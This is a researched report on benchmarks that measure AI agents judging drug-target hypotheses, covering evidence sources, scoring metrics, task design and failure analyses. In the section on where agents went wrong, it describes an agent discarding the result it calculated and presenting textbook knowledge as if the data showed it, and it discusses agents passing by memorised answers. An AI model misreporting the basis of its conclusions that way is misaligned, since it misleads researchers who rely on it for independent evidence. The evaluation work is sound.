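# Benchmarks for AI agents that test drug-target hypotheses

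## Target hypotheses and the agents that test them

A drug target is a molecule in the body, almost always a protein, whose activity a medicine changes to treat a disease. Every drug programme rests on a target hypothesis, the claim that altering a named gene or protein will change a named disease or trait in a stated context. A gene carries the instructions for making a protein, so a claim about one is usually a claim about the other. Researchers now build AI agents that test such claims by analysing biological data. They also build benchmarks to measure how well the agents do this. A benchmark is a set of claims with an answer key, called the ground truth, and an agent's score depends on how often its answers match that key.

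### Why a wrong target is expensive

More than 96% of drug development efforts fail, according to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues, 2019). The main reason for late failure is that the drug does not work against the disease. This usually emerges in a randomised controlled trial, the last step of development, after the company has paid for everything before it. Hingorani and colleagues regard such a trial as a costly way of learning that the target plays no part in the disease. That is a little too strong, since a drug can also fail because of its dose, its side effects or the choice of patients. Their calculations assume that a wrong target is the only cause of clinical failure.

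Some wrong hypotheses reach patients. In *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*, Wei Li describes a study of cancer drugs already in clinical trials, which found that cancer cells grew well without some of the proteins these drugs were meant to block. One drug, OTS964, had been reported to target the protein PBK. It actually killed cancer cells by acting on another protein, CDK11, so a trial that selected patients by their PBK levels would have chosen the wrong ones.

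The target hypothesis for the protein PCSK9 was right. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how studies of families and populations linked the protein to LDL cholesterol. People with inherited variants that weaken PCSK9 had less heart disease, which pointed to the benefit of drugs that inhibit it before results from the large trials were available.

### What counts as evidence

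The evidence on a target comes from several sources, some much closer to a patient than others.

A CRISPR screen switches many genes off or on, one per cell, and measures which changes affect a trait. Researchers typically let the cells grow, or sort them by a marker, and then sequence them to see which edits became more or less common, as *High-content CRISPR screening in tumor immunology* explains. The method shows whether changing a gene causes a change in the trait, but it does so in cells in a dish.

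Gene expression data record how active each gene is in a tissue. A gene that is more active in diseased tissue may drive the disease, or the disease may have increased the gene's activity.

Genome-wide association studies look for inherited DNA variants that are more common in people with a disease. Margolis and colleagues cite an estimate that drug mechanisms with this kind of genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of trials to launch as those without it.

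Mendelian randomisation uses inherited variants as a natural experiment. Some variants raise or lower the level of a protein, and parents pass them on at random, so carriers and non-carriers resemble the two arms of a randomised trial. The review *Mendelian Randomisation* explains that, under certain assumptions, random inheritance protects the comparison from hidden common causes and from mistaking an effect of the disease for a cause.

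Clinical trials give the most reliable evidence about a target, but *Using genetic association data to guide drug discovery and development* notes that they are typically slow and expensive. A cheaper, earlier test of a target hypothesis would therefore be very valuable.

### From a claim to a verdict

In this report, an agent is a language model that plans, runs code and uses tools over many steps to complete a task. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) distinguishes agents from two older ways of working. A conventional analysis pipeline runs steps that a developer set in advance, and a chatbot writes code that a person then has to run and check. An agent runs the tools itself, reads the results and decides what to do next. To tell the difference in practice, the paper proposes introducing an unexpected error into the run and seeing whether the system changes its approach.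 *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general biomedical agent of the same name that can use 150 specialised tools and 59 databases, and takes 6 to 24 steps on average, depending on the type of task.

The agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions, data and tools, sets its limits, and collects its final answer. This answer, called the verdict, classifies the hypothesis as supported, not supported or, in some benchmarks, undetermined.

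One example of a target hypothesis is "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 production". ZAP70 is the gene for an enzyme in T cells, which are white blood cells. When the receptor on a T cell recognises a foreign fragment, the enzyme passes the signal on to other proteins inside the cell (Kurilin, Fisher and Sennikov, 2026, *Molecular mechanisms regulating T-cell receptor signaling and T-cell function*). The T cell then releases interleukin-2, a protein that T cells need in order to multiply.

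*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows how the agent system POPPER tested this claim. The harness gave the agent the claim and a description of the available data tables, but not their contents. No table recorded regulation directly, so the agent first had to derive something measurable. It reasoned that if the claim were true, the ZAP70 protein might bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway. A language model separately checked whether this test was relevant to the claim. The agent then wrote code, loaded the data and ran a statistical test, which yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship.

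The binding data provided no evidence for the claim. The agent next compared gene activity across human tissues and found that the activity of ZAP70 rises and falls with that of the interleukin-2 pathway genes. A test on variants that alter the activity of ZAP70 produced no usable result. Finally, the agent looked at rare variants that alter the protein itself and found a strong association with immune traits. The combined evidence then passed a threshold fixed in advance, so the agent stopped and accepted the claim. If it had used up its allowance of tests first, it would have rejected the claim.

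A run like this can fail without any obvious sign of error. When POPPER tested the same kind of claim about another gene, RAB39A, it planned a reasonable test of variants near the gene, but its code only examined how those variants affect RAB39A in neutrophils, a different white blood cell that may not make interleukin-2 at all. The agent got a tiny p-value for the wrong question and accepted the claim, which the benchmark counts as false. Corpas and colleagues consider silent, plausible-looking errors the typical failure of agents in genomics. In one of their examples, a software module for agents was given an empty file and returned "all-normal" genetic results and recommended doses for 51 drugs. Its developers have since fixed it.

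### Validation and three tasks that resemble it

Validation here means testing a stated claim against data, whereas Corpas and colleagues use the word for technical checks on an analysis. Three other tasks involve the same genes and diseases, and their results can be mistaken for validation results.

Nomination means proposing or ranking targets. According to *ct-validation*, TargetBench scores lists of predicted targets partly by how many established targets they recover. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six language models which targets would enter a first clinical trial for a given disease in the following year. A model that does well at this can anticipate what companies will try, but most of what companies try fails, so it could still be poor at judging whether any one of those targets is right. Ranking also never requires the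 model to reject a claim outright.

Forecasting trial results seems more relevant to target hypotheses, because a trial does test a target, but the labels can reflect problems unrelated to the biology. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, had four models predict whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. Of the 434 stopped trials in the full data set, the stated reason was lack of efficacy or futility for only 15.7% and trouble recruiting patients for 28.1%. A model could therefore forecast well by identifying trials that will struggle to recruit, without using any knowledge of the biology.

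Literature checking means looking for support for a claim in published texts or databases. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), the possible verdicts are "support", "refute" and "uncertain". "Refute" applies if the retrieved texts contradict the claim or if a thorough search finds nothing that substantiates it. This rule is sensible for claims about scientific consensus but unsuitable for new target hypotheses, because a true hypothesis that nobody has published on would count as refuted.

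In practice, an agent may switch from one task to another. Margolis and colleagues point out that many scientific agents draw on papers and curated databases as well as raw data, which makes it hard to tell where their conclusions come from. For the ZAP70 claim, *T cell receptor–dependent S-acylation of ZAP-70 controls activation of T cells* reports that cells with a defective form of the enzyme released less interleukin-2 when stimulated. An agent that had seen this result, or one of the many descriptions of the pathway, could easily return the right verdict without opening any data tables.

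### Four ways to count right and wrong verdicts

In this example with invented numbers, an agent gives each of ten claims a confidence between 0 and 1 and accepts every claim that reaches 0.60. A "positive" is a claim labeled true in the benchmark, and a "negative" is one labeled false.

| Claim | Ground truth | Agent's confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 0.95 | accepted |
| B | positive | 0.90 | accepted |
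| C | negative | 0.80 | accepted |
| D | positive | 0.70 | accepted |
| E | negative | 0.55 | not accepted |
| F | positive | 0.45 | not accepted |
| G | positive | 0.40 | not accepted |
| H | negative | 0.30 | not accepted |
| I | negative | 0.20 | not accepted |
| J | negative | 0.10 | not accepted |

The Type I error rate is the share of negatives that the agent wrongly accepts. It accepted one of the five negatives, claim C, so the rate is 20%. Power, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of positives that the agent accepts. It accepted three of the five positives, so its power is 60%. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent that rejects every claim has a Type I error rate of zero but also has no power.

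Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. The agent accepted four claims and three were true, which gives 75%.

The fourth measure, AUROC, uses no threshold and depends only on how the claims rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. The table contains 25 such pairs, and the positive has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

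Precision is the figure that matters most to someone about to spend money on a target, and it is also the one that travels worst. It depends on how many of the tested claims are true to begin with. If that share is *s*, then

precision = (power × *s*) / (power × *s* + Type I error rate × (1 − *s*)).

Half the claims in the table are true, but the proportion is much lower among all possible gene-disease pairs. Hingorani and colleagues estimate that about one pair in 200 is causal, assuming 20,000 genes and an average of 100 causal genes per disease. With a Type I error rate of 5% and a power of 80%, both conventional in laboratory science, 92.6% of the accepted pairs would be false. Given all 20,000 genes for one disease, the agent in the table would accept 60 of the 100 causal genes and 3,980 of the others, a precision of about 1.5%. Research teams do not pick genes at random. If one in ten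 of their candidates were true, the same agent would have a precision of 25%, compared with 75% in the table.

### From a high score to a conclusion

All four measures score an agent on claims whose answers the benchmark's makers already had. Concluding from high scores that the agent can judge new target claims, whose answers nobody has, requires at least six premises. If any of them fails, the score may still be an accurate count of matches with the answer key, but the conclusion no longer follows. The following sections test these premises, roughly in order.

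1. Each claim has one answer. "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 production" leaves open the type of cell, the direction of the effect and how large an effect has to be. Huang and colleagues, in the POPPER paper, define a hypothesis as a relationship between variables in a given context. Where a benchmark leaves the context out, two careful analysts can return opposite verdicts and both be right.

2. The ground truth is right. Margolis and colleagues observe that for most proteins, the public evidence leaves open whether altering the protein affects disease in patients. Errors in the answer key work in both directions. An agent can lose credit for a correct verdict, or gain credit for sharing the benchmark's mistake.

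3. The false claims are as tempting as those met in practice. It takes little skill to reject a gene with no connection to the disease. The hard cases are proteins that go along with a disease without causing it, and here Margolis and colleagues found a clear weakness: the leading agents could carry out most of the individual analyses, but no agent reliably recognised the misleading proteins.

4. The agent could neither look up nor remember the answer. An answer can reach it through the task's data or tools, which is leakage, or from its training, which is memorisation. Siu and colleagues warn that a model "can look strong and still be reading the answer". When Huang and colleagues compared POPPER with human experts, they told the experts not to search for the claim itself and to rely on the data alone. A language model can follow the same instruction and still have the relevant papers in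 its training data.

5. The scoring rewards justified verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, bad reasoning will often land on the correct one. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which evaluates models that check biomedical claims, notes that a system may give the correct label together with evidence that is unsupported or unusable. On a new claim there is no answer key, and the evidence is all that a reader can check.

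6. The tasks are sound and numerous enough. The data supplied have to be capable of settling the claim, and there have to be enough claims for the score to be stable. In the table above, one more wrongly accepted negative would double the Type I error rate, from 20% to 40%.

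## Turning a biological claim into a task with one right answer

A benchmark can score a verdict only if competent analysts, given the same data, would reach the same one. This requires a more exact claim than biologists usually write. The claim has to specify the gene, the direction in which it changes, the trait, the cell type or patient group, and how strong an effect must be to count.

### Five ways to disagree about one claim

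The claim "Gene X drives cancer Y" specifies almost none of these. The table below shows invented findings from two analysts testing this claim. Both findings in a row can be true, yet one analyst accepts the claim and the other rejects it.

| Left open | Why one analyst accepts the claim | Why the other rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Blocking the stretch of DNA that contains X slows the cancer cells. | Destroying only the RNA copied from X does nothing, so a neighbouring gene may be responsible. |
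| Direction | Cells grow faster without X, so X affects the cancer. | A driver should speed growth up, and X slows it down. |
| Trait | Cells without X divide more slowly. | Cells without X spread to other organs just as easily. |
| Cells or patients | Loss of X kills cancer cells that carry a certain mutation. | In most cases of Y, loss of X makes no difference. |
| Strength of effect | Loss of X cuts growth by 8%, which is statistically clear. | A cut of 8% is too small to help a patient. |

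A version that prevents all five disagreements might read: "In cells from cancer Y that carry mutation Z, destroying all the RNA copied from gene X cuts growth over ten days by at least half." An analyst can test this claim, but it is much narrower. It covers cells in a dish, and a tumour in a patient may behave differently.

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) describes a task built around the problem in the first row. A screen has linked cell growth to LINC473 (an invented name), a gene whose RNA does not code for a protein. The screen used CRISPR interference, which blocks a gene at the DNA without cutting it and can also disturb whatever lies nearby. The effect on growth could therefore come from the RNA, the promoter (the stretch of DNA where copying starts) or a neighbouring gene, KIN1. To help separate these, the agent also gets a follow-up experiment with CasRx, an enzyme that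 destroys RNA and leaves the DNA alone.

The agent has to return an effect size for each of the two genes and a yes or no on advancing LINC473 as a target. OpenAI defines the effect of LINC473 as the change in growth by day 10, relative to matched controls, if the RNA were completely knocked down. Experiments rarely silence a gene completely, and a weaker knockdown usually has a weaker effect. If the definition didn't specify complete knockdown, one analyst could report the effect as measured and another could extrapolate to complete knockdown, and they would return different numbers from the same data.

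### How TxBench-PP makes a task

*TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues at the company LatchBio, 2026) contains 100 tasks with answers of this kind. The tasks cover the laboratory and animal research on small-molecule drugs that comes before human trials.

Each task begins with a decision point, a moment in a drug programme when someone has to make a decision from data. For example, they may need to work out which of the proteins that stick to a compound are its real targets and which are contaminants. Only 12 of the 100 tasks concern causal target validation. Another 21 deal with how a drug acts, and 20 with its safety and its passage through the body. The agent usually judges only one link in a target hypothesis.

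The builders then supply the data files, notes explaining them, and about as much context as a scientist would have at that point. They usually leave the choice of method to the agent, which makes the tasks harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, found that agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A prompt that names the method can hide this weakness.

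The answer must have a fixed form, such as a gene list, a number, a ranking or a choice among set options. The ground truth is the result that the supplied data support, even if the literature supports a different one.

The next step is to weed out bad tasks. Le and colleagues revised or removed a task for any of four reasons:

- An obvious shortcut gave the answer without any use of the data.
- The prompt gave away too much of the method.
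- Reasonable choices of method led to incompatible answers.
- The grading program could not tell a supported answer from one that was merely plausible.

They looked for these faults by reviewing the tasks by hand and by reading what agents had done in trial runs.

Shortcuts are especially risky in tasks about target claims, because well-known genes such as ZAP70 are good guesses. Many of the remaining TxBench-PP tasks contain a deliberate trap for agents that answer from memory, but this kind of review catches only the shortcuts that a reviewer notices. Withholding the files and counting how many tasks the agents still pass would be a more direct check, but the paper reports no such run.

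Finally, a program compares the answer with the ground truth by fixed rules. Depending on the task, it checks for matching labels, a number within a set tolerance or items in the right order. A run passes only if every required part is right. Answers that the program cannot read and runs that time out count as failures. Because the answers have a fixed form, no language model has to grade them.

### What the scores depend on

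Le and colleagues tested 16 pairs of model and harness on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 4,800 runs. The best pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the Pi harness, passed 59.3% of its runs (95% confidence interval 51.1% to 67.6%). It passed 72 tasks at least once but only 41 all three times, so a user could not rely on a single run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also in Pi, came second with 55.3%. The intervals overlap, so the order of the leading pairs is uncertain.

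The choice of harness made about as much difference as a new version of the model. The same Claude models scored 4.4 percentage points higher in Pi than in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Within Pi, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.6 points higher than Opus 4.6. OpenAI's harness, Codex, never passed any figures to the model, which put Codex at a disadvantage on tasks that depend on images.

Scores also varied with the form of the answer. The average pass rate was 57% for four task types that usually call for one number, one name or a yes or no, and 24% for four types in which the agent has to select a set from many plausible candidates. The second group includes target dependency, where the agent has to find the genes that cancer cells need. Luck may explain part of the gap, since random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time but almost never produces the right list of genes. The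 rest of the gap matters for target validation, because research teams often have to choose among many plausible candidates.

In the seven tasks closest to a real programme decision, the agent receives several kinds of evidence at once and must decide what to advance, hold or prioritise. Agents passed 35% of these runs. In one task the right answer was to advance nothing, because no compound both worked and spared healthy tissue. Agents got this right in 36% of runs, and in the others they typically advanced a compound based on its activity alone.

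A model's overall score did not predict how well it did on these decisions. Le and colleagues compared the models on six of the seven decisions and found a rank correlation of 0.08 with the overall results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Claude Opus 4.8 came first overall but last on these six, with 4 passes in 18 runs. Six decisions are too few for the exact order to mean much, but the result is a good reason not to treat the 59.3% as a measure of how well the model would judge a complete target hypothesis.

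### Where the agents went wrong

Le and colleagues read 1,834 of the Pi harness's failed runs, nearly all of them. In 67%, the agent examined the data and carried out a plausible but wrong analysis. In another 12%, it reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could identify, 40% were errors of method and 31% were cutoffs that were too strict or too loose. In one task, where models had to identify the proteins a compound binds, they kept all 33 enzymes with any sign of binding, although the data showed a clear gap between 8 strong binders and the rest.

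One of the method errors directly affects target hypotheses. In a CRISPR screen, a short piece of RNA called a guide leads the cutting enzyme to the chosen gene. Some guides match several places in the genome, often because the gene belongs to a family with similar sequences. Such a guide can kill the cell by cutting elsewhere, which makes the intended gene look essential when it is not. An analyst has to remove these guides before combining the rest into a score for each gene. In the task that tests this, agents usually skipped the step and produced lists of essential genes full of false entries from gene families. Only 16% of runs passed. A company that trusted such a list could start a drug programme on a gene that the cancer does not need.

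Careful construction also allows this task to be graded without arguing about whether the gene "drives" anything. The mistake is detectable in the data, an expert can say in advance how to handle it correctly, and a program can check whether the final list contains the false entries.

In another failure, the agent gave a textbook answer instead of the one it had calculated from the supplied data. The task was to find the drug response and gene that were most strongly linked in that data. The agent correctly calculated that the strongest link was between a vanadium compound and the gene SLC26A2, with a correlation of −0.48, but it discarded this result and answered with elesclomol and FDX1. Elesclomol carries copper into cells, and FDX1 is well known for its part in the form of cell death that the copper causes.

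An agent that answers from prior knowledge instead of the data is plainly wrong by the rules of the task. In a real project this would be less clear, because a surprising correlation from a large screen is often a fluke, and a sensible scientist gives weight to what other experiments have found. The agent's mistake is presenting prior knowledge as if the data had shown it. Someone who asked for an independent test of a hypothesis would then mistake the field's existing opinion for new evidence.

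Le and colleagues attribute 6% of all failed runs to memorised literature. This figure does not measure how much the agents relied on memory overall, because an agent that answers from memory passes when the textbook answer agrees with the data, and a review of failed runs does not include those cases.

### Starting from published claims

A benchmark builder can also start from a published claim. Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *scBench-Long* for single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. They took candidate claims from five studies, on subjects ranging from melanoma to fatal COVID-19. They kept a claim only if they could reproduce it from the data the agent would receive, and they used the reproduced result as the ground truth.

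This precaution protects against a common fault in answer keys, which is that a paper's conclusion may rest on unpublished data, an analysis that nobody can repeat, or a mistake.

The remaining steps resemble those of TxBench-PP. The agent answers in a controlled vocabulary, with set names for cell types, genes and directions of effect. The builders add wrong options that match common shortcuts, such as picking the most abundant signal or the best-known marker. In one task they swapped the labels for single cells and for clusters that contain tumour cells, and left the measurements unchanged. Many models changed the result back to what textbooks would predict, or only partly followed the data. The task catches agents that ignore the data. But a result that contradicts well-established biology can be a sign of mislabelled files, as it was here, so the task also penalises agents for a reasonable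 suspicion.

scBench-Long has only 21 tasks, but each takes a longer chain of analysis. The best of 17 pairs of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs, or 25.4%. No pair solved five of the tasks even once. Agents often got the intermediate steps right and failed to combine them. In tasks about KLF2, a gene that controls other genes in T cells, some agents estimated the activity of the KLF2 protein from the amount of its own RNA, when they should have looked at the genes it controls.

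Reproducing a claim has two limits as a source of ground truth. It confirms that the conclusion follows from the data, but the data may come from a biased sample or a faulty experiment, and a second analysis of the same files would repeat the error. It also removes most of the published target claims that the data do not support, which would make excellent negative examples because they were plausible enough to convince their authors and reviewers. *Agent-Driven Validation of Oncology Therapeutic Targets* keeps such claims. Some of the 31 claims about a gene and a disease that it turned into agent prompts came from retracted papers.

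### Newer releases and newer models

TxBench-PP contains no tasks on human genetic support for a target, although such support is among the best early evidence that a target will work in patients. Le and colleagues left it for later because they think it needs its own benchmark. LatchBio released about ten more benchmarks between October and 1 December 2026, on subjects from antibody development to rare diseases, but none of their titles mentions genetic support for drug targets. The closest benchmark is LatchBio's earlier *VariantBench*, which has 118 tasks on finding and interpreting genetic variants. Its tasks also come from published claims that the builders reproduced, and the best pass rate is 42.1%. Interpreting a variant is part of the genetic case for a target, but drug developers also need to know whether changing the gene's activity in an adult would treat the disease.

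The sequel on antibody discovery, *TxBench* (Ramasamy, Le and colleagues), uses newer models and comes closer to testing whole target hypotheses. It reports that Claude Opus 5 passed 53.0% of the counted runs, the best result among 20 model-harness pairs, and reached 71.3% on decisions about targets and therapeutic hypotheses. The agents had no internet access, and the builders disguised names that could reveal the answer.

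The failures in this benchmark show why the parts of a claim matter. Ramasamy and colleagues link 34.7% of the failures to errors such as the wrong population, the wrong denominator or the wrong quantity. Agents typically did the arithmetic correctly but answered a related, different question. A further 15.6% came from applying a result to another species, dose or disease without checking that it still held. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers assigned one main type of error to each task and counted every failure on that task under it.

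Pass rates on different benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 81.11% on *BioMysteryBench*, Anthropic's set of investigations of biological data, and leads Vals AI's leaderboard (2026). It passed 18.8% of the tasks about vaccines and treatments for respiratory viruses described in LatchBio's *Researching and Improving AI Agents for Biology*. Some of the difference reflects the subject and the form of the answers, and some may come from how builders select tasks. Reilly and colleagues, for example, rework any task that an agent passes trivially, which lowers scores. A pass rate of 59.3% on TxBench-PP therefore does not mean that an agent would be right about 59% of the decisions in an ordinary drug programme.

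### The claims that drop out

Requiring one right answer excludes some of the claims that matter most. Le and colleagues drop or revise a task when reasonable methods lead to incompatible decisions. This is common with a new target, where the screen and the patient data may support different conclusions and the verdict depends on which the analyst trusts more. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a similar concern about benchmarks that use images selected for scientific papers, since everyday laboratory work includes many failed experiments and conflicting observations.

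There is a good argument for leaving out claims on which experts disagree for sound reasons, because an answer key that matches one expert's view measures agreement with that expert rather than accuracy. Fixed answers can be unfair even on clearer questions. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that their grading will reject some valid conclusions they did not anticipate.

But experts can also agree that the data do not settle a question, and a benchmark can score that answer as strictly as any other. In one scBench-Long task, the agent compared tumour cells attached to T cells with unattached tumour cells. The attached cells had more active immune-response genes. This could mean that tumour cells with this activity attract T cells, that contact with T cells changes them, or that RNA from the T cells had contaminated the sample. The right answer was that the data could not establish the direction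 of cause and effect, and no pair of model and harness passed. In another task, the agent had to decide whether one family of signals dominated the communication between human and monkey cells in an embryo. The right answer was that none did, and only 2 of 50 runs passed.

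## Laboratory screens as ground truth

A CRISPR screen tests thousands of genes in the same way and labels each one, so a single experiment can supply thousands of positives and negatives. Many of these labels are public. BioGRID (2025) reports that its open database, ORCS, held 1,952 human screens from 358 publications in September 2025. Benchmark builders can use these labels without interpreting anyone's conclusions. But a screen tests something narrower than most target hypotheses, and repeating the same screen would change some of the labels.

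### From edited cells to a list of hits

In a CRISPR screen, several guides target each gene, because any one of them may fail. In a screen for drug resistance, researchers grow the edited cells with the drug, then compare how common each guide is in the survivors and in untreated cells (Dildabayeva, Samarkhanova and Lezina, *Beyond Homologous Recombination*, 2026). If a gene's guides are more common in the survivors, losing that gene helps cells survive the drug, and if they are rarer, losing it makes cells more vulnerable. Software combines the results for each gene's guides into one score, and every gene past a chosen threshold is a hit.

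The BioGRID ORCS record *CRISPR Screen Dataset* covers a screen in which researchers knocked out 17,627 genes in the pancreatic cancer cell line BxPC-3 and followed the cells' growth for 21 days. It lists 1,876 hits at a false discovery rate (FDR) below 5%. The FDR is the expected share of false hits in the list, so up to about 94 of these hits may be false.

The database's curators estimated these FDRs from a later reanalysis of the data. They compared each gene with a set of genes that almost all cell lines need and a set that almost none need. Other reference sets could have produced a different list. Addgene's *The Open Repository of CRISPR Screens* explains that the database keeps the original authors' threshold for most screens. The definition of a "hit" therefore varies across the database.

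### One cell type, one readout, one threshold

Dildabayeva and colleagues reanalysed ten studies of resistance to the cancer drug olaparib, which covered 19 combinations of study and cell line. They found 163 genes that were resistance hits in at least two combinations, but for 54 of these, all the support came from a single publication. Some genes had opposite effects in different cancers. For example, loss of PPP2R2A made lung cancer cells more sensitive to drugs of olaparib's class, but the gene was a resistance hit in prostate cancer screens. A benchmark therefore has to specify the cells before it can grade the claim that "losing PPP2R2A causes resistance to olaparib".

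The readout also limits what a hit can show. *Evaluating transportability of in vitro cellular models to in vivo human phenotypes* (Howe, Aulchenko and colleagues, 2025) used a screen that measured how much insulin pancreatic cells contain. The team that ran the screen had acknowledged that the amount the cells release may matter more for diabetes.

The effect of the threshold is easiest to see where two laboratories have screened the same cells. In *Agreement between two large pan-cancer CRISPR-Cas9 gene dependency data sets*, Dempster, Pacini and colleagues (2019) compared screens of 147 cancer cell lines by the Broad Institute and the Sanger Institute. They looked closely at 49 genes that only some of the lines need. The Broad scores were very good at separating the lines that Sanger called dependent on a gene from the rest (AUROC 0.94). Yet when both institutes' scores were cut at an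 FDR of 5%, only about a quarter of the Broad's "dependent" calls were also "dependent" in the Sanger data. A single gene, HSPA5, accounted for about half of the Broad's extra calls. The two sets of scores ranked the cells similarly, but a benchmark built on the yes-or-no labels would have had quite different correct answers depending on which institute's data it used.

Some of this variation comes from the analysis, not the cells. In one set of published CRISPR data, *Rscreenorm* reports that 34% of hits overlapped between screens when the scores were normalized with a common method, and 84% with a new one. The same score is also weaker evidence in a noisy screen, so DepMap, a project that maps which genes cancer cells need, publishes a probability of dependency alongside its raw effect scores.

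### A hit, a regulator and a drug target

A benchmark may confuse three claims about a gene: that it was a hit in this screen, that it regulates the trait in people, and that it is a good drug target. RPS8 and LDLR show how much these claims can differ. RPS8 encodes part of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. LDLR encodes the receptor that removes LDL cholesterol from the blood.

| Statement | RPS8 and cancer growth | LDLR and cholesterol |
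|---|---|---|
| It was a hit in a screen | True. Cancer cells without it grow poorly. | True. Cells without it store less cholesterol in their lysosomes (the compartments where cells break things down). |
| It regulates the trait in people | True, but in nearly all tissues. | True, but in the other direction. People with a defective copy have more LDL cholesterol in their blood. |
| It is a good target for a drug that blocks it | False. Healthy cells need it as well. | False. Blocking it would raise LDL cholesterol. |

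The LDLR figures come from Howe and colleagues, who tested whether screen results hold in people. For each hit, they compared the effect of losing the gene in the screen with the effect of rare inherited variants that disable it, using the genomes of about 500,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank. They tested four kinds of screen, each against the human trait it was meant to model. Only the results for cholesterol storage in lysosomes, a model of LDL cholesterol in blood, clearly held in people.

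The results for height show how a check that ignores the direction of an effect can mislead. Among genes that affected the growth of cartilage cells, 16.5% also had evidence of an effect on height, compared with 10.3% of other genes. This difference seems to support the screen modestly, but the screen could not predict which way a gene would change height. For about half of the genes, the evidence linked faster cell growth to being taller, and for the other half it linked faster growth to being shorter. These negative results are not conclusive, because disabling variants are rare, which limits the statistical power, and two of the four screens used mouse cells.

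### How AssayBench turns screens into tasks

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on the first of the three statements. A team at the drug company Genentech released it in May 2026. A model reads a description of a screen and has to name 100 genes that were hits, strongest first. *AssayBench* uses a ranked list because asking about each gene separately would take more than 20 million queries.

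The dataset draws on the 1,952 human screens in ORCS and 19 from newer papers. It excludes screens without a usable hit criterion and screens in which every gene was a hit, and it merges 32 apparent repeats into 16 entries. Some screens have hits in both directions, such as genes whose loss speeds growth and genes whose loss slows it. Each of these screens becomes up to three entries, one for each direction and one for both together. The final dataset has 1,920 entries, with an average of 13,826 genes tested in each.

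Because the studies scored their genes in different ways, De Brouwer and colleagues converted every score to a common scale, called relevance:

1. They turned each measure in the hit criterion into a percentile within the screen.
2. Where the criterion used two measures, they combined the percentiles with a geometric mean. A gene at 0.99 for the size of its effect and 0.96 for statistical significance gets √(0.99 × 0.96) = 0.975.
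3. They dropped screens in which this combined score did not reproduce the original hit labels, with an AUROC of 0.95 as the minimum.
4. They set the relevance of every non-hit to 0 and gave hits in the opposite direction a negative value.

The conversion produces graded relevance scores, but they remain close to yes-or-no labels. In the BxPC-3 screen, hits make up the top 10.6% of genes. Under these rules, the strongest hit would get a relevance of 1.00, the weakest about 0.89, and the gene just below the threshold 0. The choice of threshold therefore affects the answer key more than differences in strength among the hits do.

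The entries are split by year of publication into 1,349 for training (before 2021), 218 for tuning (2021) and 334 for testing (after 2021). The 19 newer screens, from five papers published between September 2025 and April 2026, form a separate set. The sets also differ in what their screens measure. Screens of growth and survival make up 70% of the training entries and 13% of the test entries, while 17 of the 19 newest screens measure molecular outputs such as gene activity.

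### Adjusted nDCG, with five genes

The main metric is adjusted normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It gives credit for each hit in the model's list, and more for hits near the top. To calculate the DCG, each gene's relevance is divided by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its position in the list, and the results are added up.

In an invented screen of five genes, A has a relevance of 1.0, B has 0.8, and C, D and E are non-hits. A model required to list three genes answers B, D, A.

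| Position | Divisor | Model's list | Credit | Best possible list | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 0.80 | A | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.585 | D | 0 | B | 0.505 |
| 3 | 2 | A | 0.50 | C | 0 |
| Total (DCG) | | | 1.30 | | 1.505 |

Dividing the model's total by the best possible total gives the nDCG, 1.30 / 1.505 = 0.864. This sounds impressive, but with two hits among five genes even a random list does well. The average relevance is 1.8 / 5 = 0.36, so a random list has an expected DCG of 0.36 × (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) = 0.767 and an nDCG of 0.510. The adjustment rescales the score so that a random list gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

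adjusted nDCG = (nDCG − random nDCG) / (1 − random nDCG) = (0.864 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = 0.72.

Genes that the screen never tested drop out of the list, and the genes below them move up. If the model had answered B, X, A, where X is an untested gene, A would have moved up to position 2 and the score would have been 0.90. The rule is reasonable, since a model can't determine which genes were in the library, but it means that an untested gene lowers the score less than a non-hit does.

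### A simple count nearly matches the best model

De Brouwer and colleagues compared language models with a gene-frequency baseline. For each type of trait, the baseline lists the 100 genes that were most often hits in the training screens. It ignores all other details of the screen, including the cell line and the drug.

| Method | Adjusted nDCG, 334 test entries | Share of hits in the list | Adjusted nDCG, 19 newest screens |
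|---|---|---|---|
| Three language models combined | 0.163 | 22.0% | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 22.3% | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 19.8% | 0.098 |
| Gene-frequency baseline | 0.133 | 22.0% | 0.089 |
| Biomni agent with Claude 4 | 0.108 | 17.0% | 0.073 |

(The share of hits is adjusted for screens that have fewer than 100 hits.)

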